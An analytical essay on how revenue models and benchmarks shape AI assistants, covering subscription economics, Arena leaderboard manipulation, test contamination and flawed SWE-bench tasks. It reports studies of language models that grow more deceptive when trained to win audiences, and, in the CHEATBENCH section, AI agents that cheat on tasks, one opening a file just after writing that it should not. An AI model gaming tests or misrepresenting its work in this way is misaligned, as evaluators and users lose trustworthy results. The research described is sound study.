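Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads. The company's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads placed beside a conversation would reward time spent and return visits, although the most useful conversation may be short. It gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and other causes, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for a chance to sell something, and the user might not be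 able to tell whether that had shaped the advice.

The argument is good, but it also suits a company that earns its money from businesses and subscribers. Anthropic left itself room to change course, but said it would be open about its reasons if it did. It still ruled out ads after its stock market flotation in November, though Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that the company's large financial commitments could test that position.

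### Flat subscriptions pay for staying

A subscriber who pays a flat fee brings in the same revenue whether they send three messages a month or three thousand, but the company pays for the computing power each message uses. If p is the monthly price, c the monthly cost of serving the subscriber and d the chance that they cancel in a given month, the subscriber is worth about (p − c)/d in total. At a price of $20, a cost of $5 and a 10% chance of cancelling, that is $150. Halving the chance of cancelling doubles the total to $300. Cutting the monthly cost to $2 raises it only to $180, but may be easier.

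Subscriptions have a clear advantage over advertising, because the company saves money when it solves a problem in one message instead of six. Subscribers also decide every month whether the product is worth paying for. OpenAI made this case in 2025, arguing that people ChatGPT helps will become long-term subscribers and that less time spent in the product often means it worked.

A subscription brings in the same revenue whether someone benefits from the product, forgets to cancel, or stays because they no longer feel able to write without help. A company can also lower its costs by giving heavy users a cheaper model or a tighter limit, which they may not notice for some time.

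In a US court case over how much use a flat fee buys, subscribers sued Anthropic, claiming it misled them by advertising its Max plans as offering "5x or 20x more usage". Anthropic replied that the plaintiffs had ignored the wording of its promises, as Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* reported in September 2026. In November a judge let key claims proceed and dismissed others, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*. The judge did not decide whether Anthropic had misled anyone.

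### Billing by the token pays for consumption

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from metered use of its models and from subscriptions, according to its prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Charging by use gives a seller a reason to prefer an assistant that writes three drafts when one would do.

In the same prospectus, however, Anthropic told investors that its Opus 5.5 model had cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. A customer would have to run two-thirds more tasks on Opus 5.5 to spend as much as before.

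A seller might accept this because customers who know what a finished task costs can switch to a cheaper supplier, and because a lower price makes some tasks worth doing for the first time. The figure is Anthropic's own, so it is better evidence of what the company thinks will attract buyers than of the exact saving. Token billing therefore rewards efficiency when customers count finished work, but much less when they treat token use as an achievement in itself, as some employers do.

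### How OpenAI came to count its users

OpenAI did not always pay much attention to usage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. One was Nick Turley, who joined in the summer of 2022 to help develop products that would make money and now runs ChatGPT. In early 2023, a few months after the chatbot's release, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month.

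Turley recalled that this was controversial. Until then, success had meant impressing people with demonstrations of new research. Turley summed up the objection as "Why would it matter if people use the thing or not?" A researcher could reasonably ask that about a demonstration, but the question makes less sense for a product, which can't help people unless they use it.

By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for OpenAI's product team. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement", and a spokeswoman said return visits show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That October, a "Code Orange" memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

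OpenAI also had a larger goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It missed that target, along with several monthly sales targets in early 2026, after Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The misses made people inside OpenAI worry about whether the company could support its spending on computing infrastructure. ChatGPT passed one billion weekly users by the end of August 2026, at most eight months late.

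Raising the user count can become urgent even if nobody at the company thinks it measures benefit. Investors and lenders need some sign that revenue will come, and users are easier to count than future profits.

One employee also told The Information, a technology news site, that every big upgrade used to bring a surge in use. Several said that more recently, gains in the model's intelligence did not seem to matter to most of the chatbot's users, even as their number grew. Earlier versions may already have handled most everyday requests well enough, or the new answers may have been better in ways that users could not see, such as a sounder reading of a lab result. Staff impressions are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

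In both cases, a team that pursues usage would have less reason to make the model more capable and more reason to work on things people notice at once. Some of those things, such as flattery, are not real improvements, but others are. Under a "code red" in December 2025, OpenAI postponed its advertising plans to work on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, as Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'* reported.

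### A game between two firms

A company might tune its product for engagement even when it sees that this does users no good, because a rival could do the same. Suppose two firms sell similar assistants. Each can either hold back, building only features it believes help users, or tune for engagement. The table gives their profits, with firm A's first.

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B tunes for engagement |
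|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **Firm A tunes for engagement** | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

A earns more by tuning whatever B does. It earns 7 instead of 5 if B holds back, and 3 instead of 2 if B tunes. The same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms tune and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 5 if both had held back.

The result depends on why a firm that tunes alone earns 7. It takes users from its rival because its product is more pleasant to try, and those users cannot tell that it helps them less. If everyone could judge the benefit before choosing, they would go to the firm that held back, which might then earn 7 while the other earned 2.

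Now let a share q of users be able to judge, and let profits change in proportion. A firm that tunes against a restrained rival earns 7 − 5q, and the restrained rival earns 2 + 5q. The other two outcomes stay the same. There are three cases:

- When q is below 0.2, tuning is still the better choice whatever the rival does, and both firms tune.
- When q is between 0.2 and 0.4, each firm does best by doing the opposite of its rival. One tunes for the users who cannot judge, and the other holds back and serves more of those who can.
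- When q is above 0.4, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does, and both firms hold back.

With these numbers, restraint earns a firm more even when far fewer than half of users can judge the product. Different numbers would change the thresholds, but an informed minority can protect other users if losing that minority would cost the firm enough money.

Users may also discover the tuning after they have chosen. A firm that tunes alone might earn 7 a quarter until its users notice, then 2 a quarter. If it values each quarter's profit at 90% of the previous quarter's, tuning pays only if users take more than eight quarters to notice. A rival's reaction can also deter tuning. If users never notice but the rival would notice and start tuning too, leaving each with 3 a quarter, the firm does better to hold back if it expects the rival to notice within six quarters.

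Those delays matter because firms have the least incentive to avoid the harms that users are slowest to discover. A user will soon notice an assistant that sends too many notifications, but a gradual loss of writing skill could take years to show, and the user might never connect it with the product.

The game may also help explain why a company might treat some customers differently from others. A business that buys software work can run the program and compare the bill with a competitor's, but someone who asks for advice about a marriage may never learn whether another assistant would have advised them better.

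### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for audiences that could not check what they read. In three simulated markets, a model wrote a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign statement from a candidate's biography, or a social media post from a news article. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 people with different life stories. Each member read two competing messages, wrote down their thoughts and picked one.

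El and Zou tried two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that produced it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought. For each market, they trained on 1,024 source texts and tested on another 1,024. They then used GPT-4o to check each message for problems such as false claims about a product.

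The table shows the results for text feedback, which had a slightly higher average win rate with the audience. A win rate of 50% would mean the trained model did no better than the original. The last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

| Market and model | Win rate against the original | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
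| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The problem became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose the most, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. One article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post put the number at 80. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

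These results are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales, measured as wins in a simulated contest, with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. In the run where sales rose 6.3 points, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%, and in the run where deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%, sales rose 5.9 points. The election figures combine a gain by Llama with harms by Qwen.

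Success and harm also did not always occur together. Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate. With rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches won no more often than before, but the number that misrepresented the product rose from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15. Greater success cannot explain that increase. It may have been a side effect of the training, or partly chance, since the counts are so small.

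El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the simulated figure. This supports the claim that the training made the descriptions more persuasive, though participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy.

They also repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, defined by traits such as age, education and income instead of life stories. The trained models again won more often. On average across models and methods, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, while election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%. Disinformation on social media rose by an average of 9%, entirely because of one of the four training runs. The findings on misrepresentation and populism therefore look more robust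 than the striking finding on disinformation.

A supplier can block some of this training. OpenAI's service rejected the election material when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on it. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract engagement.

In the terms of the two-firm game, the simulated audience had a q close to zero, because its members saw the two messages but not the product description or news article behind them. A false claim could therefore win votes without being penalised. El and Zou expect that real users might reduce the harm by drawing on what they know and penalising fabrications. Buyers can do that when they find that a phone case advertised as silicone is made of something else, but usually only after they have paid for it.

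## How benchmark scores rise without the model becoming more useful

The simulated readers in El and Zou's experiment chose between two messages without seeing the facts behind them. Visitors to Arena, the best-known public leaderboard for chatbots, often do the same. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, for a tie or for "both are bad". Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. By June 2026 it had collected more than 10 million votes, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

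Arena turns votes into scores with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the chance that A wins a vote is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead just over 51%. Scores near the top are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the first-placed model beat the twentieth in only 58% of votes. That implies a gap of about 56 points, or three points per place.

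A small gain in score can move a model up several places, and a company can achieve that gain without making the model more useful. It can pick whichever of many versions scored highest by chance, tailor the model to voters' tastes, train it on the test questions, let it satisfy a grader without doing the task, or publish only the favourable results.

### Picking the luckiest version

A company can raise its published score without improving its model by submitting several equally good versions and publishing only the highest score. If the voting adds random error to each score, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of ten scores will exceed the true level by 1.54σ on average, and the best of 27 by about 2σ.

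After n votes, σ is roughly 347/√n points, ignoring ties, if the model meets evenly matched opponents whose own scores are well established. The table shows how much selection alone would then add.

| Versions tested | Expected excess | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 22 points | 13 points |
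| 50 | 2.25σ | 25 points | 14 points |

If places are three points apart, 22 points span about seven places. If the versions differ in quality, part of the winner's lead reflects that difference.

Hays and colleagues prove that submitting copies of a model can benefit a company even when every copy appears publicly and voters behave exactly as Arena's formula assumes. Each copy gives the company another chance at a high rank. It also adds a competitor, which may help or hurt the original, but that effect shrinks as votes accumulate. A copy is worth submitting when the model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of topping a ranking the company cares about, such as the one for cheap models.

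### The dispute over private testing

The main evidence that companies selected versions in this way comes from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They analysed about two million votes on 243 models from 42 companies and research groups, from January 2024 to April 2025. Between January and March 2025, they also sampled comparisons between pairs of models on the site and counted the unreleased models that appeared under code names. Meta had 27 of them shortly before it released Llama 4, Google had 10, and academic labs had none. Companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

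Singh and colleagues then tried it themselves by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also examined which companies receive the questions that visitors type into Chatbot Arena, since companies can use these for training. It estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. To test how much such data might help, the researchers trained a small model three times, taking none, 30% or 70% of its examples from Arena. An AI judge compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena questions. The model won 23.5% of comparisons with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU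 did not improve, going from 66.5% to 64.4% and then 65.9%.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. The flat MMLU scores only weakly support this, because practice at answering visitors' questions would be unlikely to teach a model more facts. Better evidence is that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January, so a company that had the December questions could train on some of January's test in advance.

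Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show one of their models less often than its rivals.

LMArena disputed most of the findings of *The Leaderboard Illusion* in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine versions in 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. This answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of unequal advantage, since a rule open to everyone still favours companies with many versions to submit.

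LMArena has the better case on the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent figures from their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and one of about 50 points from twenty. LMArena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table above. Even 11 points would have moved a model up three or four places on the 2026 leaderboard.

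As LMArena added, the advantage fades as new votes arrive, but it fades gradually. If the score pools old and new votes, an 11-point excess from 3,000 votes would still be 6.6 points after 2,000 more. This matters because a company gets much of its publicity in the first days after a launch.

LMArena also correctly pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so their scores show no real difference between them. Chance can easily produce a 17-point gap when the margins are about 20 points, but a company that may choose between the copies can still publish the higher score. As of March 2026, Arena did not allow ties in its ranks, so readers saw such differences as differences in rank.

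Singh and colleagues report that fully open models make up 8.9% of the leaderboard and models with downloadable weights another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%. LMArena put open models' share at 40.9% and accused them of counting only 8.8%. The totals are close, so the two sides mainly disagree about which models to call open. LMArena acknowledged showing the best models more often, which it said improves visitors' experience.

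A gain on ArenaHard is not a gain on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, but a correlation found among existing models may not hold for one trained on similar questions. I think the evidence supports a modest advantage for a few large companies, which is a good reason to distrust small differences in rank but not to dismiss the ranking.

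LMArena has since gained a commercial interest too. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations to businesses and to the labs it ranks, and by June 2026 its annualised revenue from these sales was $100 million. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

### Tuning a model to voters' taste

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. The announcement, as quoted by the newsletter thezvi, reported a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, but it was not the one people could download.

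After users complained, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, below several older models, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The rules had not expressly forbidden customised versions, and the model's name on the site included "Experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes. But Meta had not said that the score came from a different model from the one it was giving away.

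Luck probably explains little of a thirty-place fall, so most of the difference must have come from the tuning. Only four models ranked between Singh and colleagues' identical copies, and even the best of 27 equally good versions would gain perhaps 20 points by chance.

Arena's rules are now stricter. Under its policy, updated in April (Arena, 2026), a developer must confirm in writing that the version it tests is identical to the one it plans to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested.

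Voters did prefer the tuned version, and LMArena argues that helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" is a good thing. This argument works if voters prefer what helps them, but it is weaker if they are responding to presentation. LMArena tries to separate out the effect of presentation with a method called style control.

Style control adds four terms to the formula, one each for an answer's length and its numbers of headings, list items and bold passages. The logarithm of the odds that A wins becomes

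(ln 10 / 400)(R_A − R_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z measures how far the two answers differ on one feature. For length, the calculation starts with (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), so answers of 300 and 100 tokens give 0.5. The analyst then rescales these values to have a standard deviation of 1 across all votes. Next, the analyst estimates the scores together with the γs, which measure how strongly each feature sways voters. The resulting scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers looked alike. Style control has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025.

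The experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth with style control switched on, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. This drop is much smaller than the one to 32nd, which suggests the tuning changed more than length and layout.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides recent estimates of voters' taste. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and people at a conference and online compared the chatbots without knowing which was which. Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it before people voted again. The table shows the γs from both rounds beside the ones Arena published in 2024.

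| Feature | Arena, 2024 | First round, October 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

A γ of 0.394 means that if two answers are otherwise equal, one that is longer by one standard deviation wins about 60% of the time. The 2026 figures come from 795 and 1,096 votes by a self-selected group and have wide margins of error, so the apparent swings between rounds may be noise. The preference for length is clearer in the raw votes. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Its win rate ranged from 57% when it was only slightly longer to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

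Some agents responded to this preference. The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had ranked last, with a median answer length of 61 tokens. After the agent saw the votes, the median rose to 508 tokens and the chatbot's gap to a reference model shrank from 207 points to 35, even with style control. Across the ten chatbots, changes in people's ratings were not clearly related to changes in benchmark scores.

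Those longer answers may well have been more useful, since a 61-token reply often leaves something out. Style control cannot show whether they were, because it treats all the benefit of length as presentation, even when the extra words contain information the reader needed. Its four terms also do not measure flattery or warmth.

### Voters who manipulate, and voters who grow stricter

Someone who wants to raise a model's rank on a public leaderboard could also vote dishonestly. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested this and other ways to raise a model's rank, using about 100,000 public votes covering 55 models. Adding dishonest votes equal to a tenth of the total raised some models by up to 20 places. Adding copies of unrelated models could raise a model by 15 places, as could asking many questions in a language the favoured model handled unusually well.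 Together, these last two methods raised one model by 45 places.

These results show what is possible, but they do not suggest that any company has done it. Fleisig and colleagues did not try to move the live rankings. In their data, a rise of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes. They estimate that the effort needed grows in proportion to the total number of votes, so the same rise on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million, would take perhaps 100,000. Arena's smaller rankings, such as those for coding and search, are easier targets.

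Honest voters can also change their standards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. On average, 17.1% of votes were "both are bad", and for the same pair that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among votes from the same network address, a rough proxy for the same person.

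Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would have scored 78% against one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers in a pair about as often at the end of that period as at the start. A company that tracks only the share of satisfied users could therefore miss real progress, or mistake higher expectations for a fault in its latest version. Comparisons between models are more reliable over time, since voters' choice of the better model in a pair did not drift in 2024.

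### Training on the test

A fixed test has the opposite weakness, because its questions stay the same long enough for models to learn them. Researchers call this contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways it happens. Text collected from the web may include the test itself, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. The examples used for fine-tuning may include similar questions. A developer may also add the test questions to the training data to raise the score. Searching the training text for exact matches misses paraphrases and translations.

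Meta's report on Llama 2 found that over 16% of MMLU questions were contaminated, as *MMBench-Live* (2026) notes. Suppose a model would score 70% without having seen any of the questions, but gets every leaked question right. If 16% of the questions leaked, its score rises to 0.84 × 70 + 16, or 74.8%. Models do not memorise everything they see, so 4.8 points is close to the most that leaks on this scale could add to its score, but that is enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models.

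Whether contamination changes the rankings depends on whether it raises some models' scores more than others. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cites work showing that inflated scores need not change the rankings. If every company trains on the same web pages, all their scores may rise together. However, *MMBench-Live* cites controlled experiments in which even limited contamination inflated scores substantially and helped larger models more, which would distort comparisons between large and small models.

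Contamination is also more likely to affect easy questions than hard ones. Easy questions are more likely to appear word for word online, while specialists write the hard ones in more controlled settings, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026). On an old test, a model's results on the few hard, unexposed questions may therefore measure its ability better than its average score does.

Much of the leakage of benchmark questions into training data is accidental, and developers can reduce it if they look. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, two of the ten AI agents checked their public training data without being asked and found benchmark questions there. GPT-6 Astra retrained its model from scratch both times it found some. MiMo-V2.6-Pro removed more than 200,000 rows of data.

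A model can also gain points by learning a test's format without seeing its questions. One chatbot in the same experiment scored 2.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, because it left out the required final line in 1,504 of 1,584 answers. Training it to write that line could have raised its score greatly without teaching it any science.

### Satisfying the grader without doing the task

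Many newer benchmarks give the model a task to do on a computer instead of a question to answer. A model acting as an agent, which can open files and run programs, may find a way to score well without doing the task, for example by coming across a copy of the answer. Code can also be unusable even when it passes its tests without such a shortcut.

In *CHEATBENCH*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents try to cheat. They built tasks in nine categories, including mathematics, writing, biology and software. Each task made clear that the user expected independent work, but also offered a chance to cheat, such as a clue leading to someone else's answer. They counted acting on the clue as cheating, even if the attempt failed, but not just noticing it. In a tenth category, sycophancy, they instead measured how far a model shifted its forecasts towards the user's views or interests.

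Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest average cheating rate across all ten categories, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 77.9%. Seven of the nine agents were above 40%. In one case Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's work, then opened the file in its next step.

Telling agents to do their own work often reduced cheating but did not end it, and one model cheated more when told this. The software that connects a model to its tools also affected how often it cheated. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 41.6% of the time with its maker's software and 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative.

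On a matched set of tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer chances to cheat than three recent models and took fewer of those they found. Higher capability may therefore make scores less trustworthy, but it doesn't have to. Across the nine categories other than sycophancy, Claude Opus 5 cheated about 49% of the time and its successor, Opus 5.5, about 11%.

These rates do not show how far published benchmark scores are inflated, because Phan and colleagues planted most of the opportunities to cheat, and an ordinary test may offer none. They also caution that an agent with a low rate may still cheat in ways they did not test. But agents have also cheated on public benchmarks by fetching reference solutions, according to investigations they cite, and the testing company Artificial Analysis now corrects its coding scores for such behaviour.

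### Publishing only the flattering results

A company can mislead buyers even if every score it publishes is accurate. Suppose two companies have equally good models and run the same 20 tests. Each model will score higher on about ten of them by chance, so each company can publish only those results and appear to have the better model.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the benchmarks that 11 companies highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one company's releases and 38.5% in only one release. Different companies also described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities. Baack and colleagues argue that highlighted benchmarks serve less as standard measurements than as marketing material.

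The figures fit that view but do not prove it. Companies make different products, and they have good reason to drop a test once most models get nearly everything right. There is also still some overlap in the tests they report. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists 11 commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026, and eight of them reported MMLU or its harder successor. Whatever the motive, buyers often cannot compare two models on the same tests, and neither a plain average nor the weights that Haupt and colleagues derived can include unpublished results.

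A widely reported test may also be a poor guide to what buyers want. AIME, a school mathematics competition, was one of the few benchmarks that many companies highlighted in 2025. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, scores on the 2026 version had almost no relation to people's ratings (rank correlation 0.10). Voters ranked the chatbot with the best AIME score eighth of ten, partly because it sometimes used up its space on hidden reasoning and had to give a hurried answer.

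Other benchmarks matched people's ratings much more closely. WildBench, in which an AI model judges answers to everyday questions, had a rank correlation of 0.95 with those ratings, and overall benchmark progress had a rank correlation of 0.73. These figures are rough because they cover only ten chatbots, but they suggest that benchmarks can predict which chatbots people will prefer when the test tasks resemble what people ask chatbots to do.

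### Sealed questions, full disclosure and fresh tasks

Keeping test questions secret is the most direct defence against contamination. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, publishes a leaderboard and a few examples but keeps its real questions private. Outsiders therefore cannot easily repeat the test or check it for mistakes.

Keeping benchmark questions secret also becomes less effective over time. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that restricted questions can still reach training data indirectly, for example when one model is trained on another's answers. They can also leak in a simpler way. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every question during testing, so the tester has to trust the company not to keep them.

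Keeping questions secret does not prevent selection, because a company can still submit many versions and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score permanently and limit how many versions each company can test at once, perhaps to three. The best of 27 versions could still owe its score partly to luck, but readers who saw all the scores would know to discount it.

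LMArena chose a milder rule, labelling a score provisional until 2,000 new votes came in, but only if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. A company could therefore test exactly ten, gain 1.54σ on average and avoid the provisional label. The April 2026 policy instead lists scores from pre-release testing as preliminary at launch. Arena still defends pre-release testing, arguing that companies would otherwise test their versions without the public's involvement.

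Hays and colleagues propose a scoring rule to discourage companies from submitting copies of the same model to a leaderboard. Each company would rank its own models before seeing the votes. If the votes then put a lower-ranked model above a higher-ranked one, both would receive the lower of the two scores. A company with two identical copies would have to guess which one would score higher by luck, and if it guessed wrong, it would lose the higher score. The researchers prove that a company would gain very little from submitting copies under this rule, and that honest rankings would make the leaderboard more accurate.

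New test tasks protect against memorised answers until they enter models' training data. *MMBench-Live* keeps adding new questions about images, and *Uncheatable Eval* measures how well a model predicts newly published text. Predicting an article is quite different from helping a reader, though *Uncheatable Eval* cites evidence that models which do it well also tend to score higher on knowledge, code and mathematics.

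New questions make it harder to compare scores from month to month, and the judges may have changed too. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some old models in the test unchanged as a reference. When they used votes on other unchanged models to correct each model's record, the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes shrank from 1.40 percentage points to 0.19.

Arena argues that models should be tested in ordinary use, because fixed benchmarks fail once models detect that they are being tested. It has added a ranking that penalises agents for unrequested actions, misattributed facts and false claims to have finished a task. According to IT之家, several OpenAI models lead the preliminary results, while Claude Opus 5.5 is sixth. On CheatBench, however, Opus 5.5 had by far the lowest cheating rate, while the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol was 72%. Arena's ranking measures behaviour in everyday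 requests and CheatBench measures it when models are tempted to cheat, so a buyer would need to know which is closer to the work they plan to hand over.

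## How well coding benchmarks predict useful software work

Buyers who want an agent to fix software can consult benchmarks built from that kind of work. The best known, SWE-bench, takes its tasks from bugs that programmers reported and fixed in real projects. According to The Decoder, Anthropic and OpenAI have regularly cited scores on the benchmark's main version to show their models' progress. SWE-bench uses a narrower definition of a fix than a working programmer would, so a score of 80% does not necessarily mean that an agent can fix four bugs out of five to a programmer's standard.

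### From a bug report to a score

One SWE-bench task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django's check on new usernames accepted names that ended in a line break, because the pattern it used ended in a symbol that permits one. A programmer fixed the bug by replacing that symbol with a stricter one.

The benchmark's makers collected repairs like this from 12 open source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each task pairs a report of a problem, called an issue, with the proposed code change that resolved it, called a pull request. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and writes a patch (a set of edits). A program then runs two sets of tests the model has not seen. One set fails on the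 old code and should pass once the bug is gone. For Django, such a test might submit a name with a final line break and check that Django refuses it. The other set passed before the repair and should still pass, which shows that the patch did not break the features those tests cover. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

These tests run the code, but nobody reads it. A patch could copy the same ten lines into five places, or ignore the project's conventions so that the next programmer struggles to follow it, and still earn full credit. Faults like these matter little at first but add a good deal of work over the years that people maintain the program.

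### Why OpenAI stopped using the benchmark

In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three per task, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other companies to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to model limitations or flawed tasks.

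At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task description did not mention. For example, the tests for one task from Pylint, a code-checking tool, accepted only patches that created a function named `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

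Those faulty tasks come to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If all the others are sound, a model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 84%, not far above the best score at the time. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Because faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, a gain of a few points no longer had a clear meaning.

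OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The top score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An AI-assisted review judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. Even by the lower estimate, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so at least 7.7 points of the top score must have come from broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests that could not catch an incomplete repair, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

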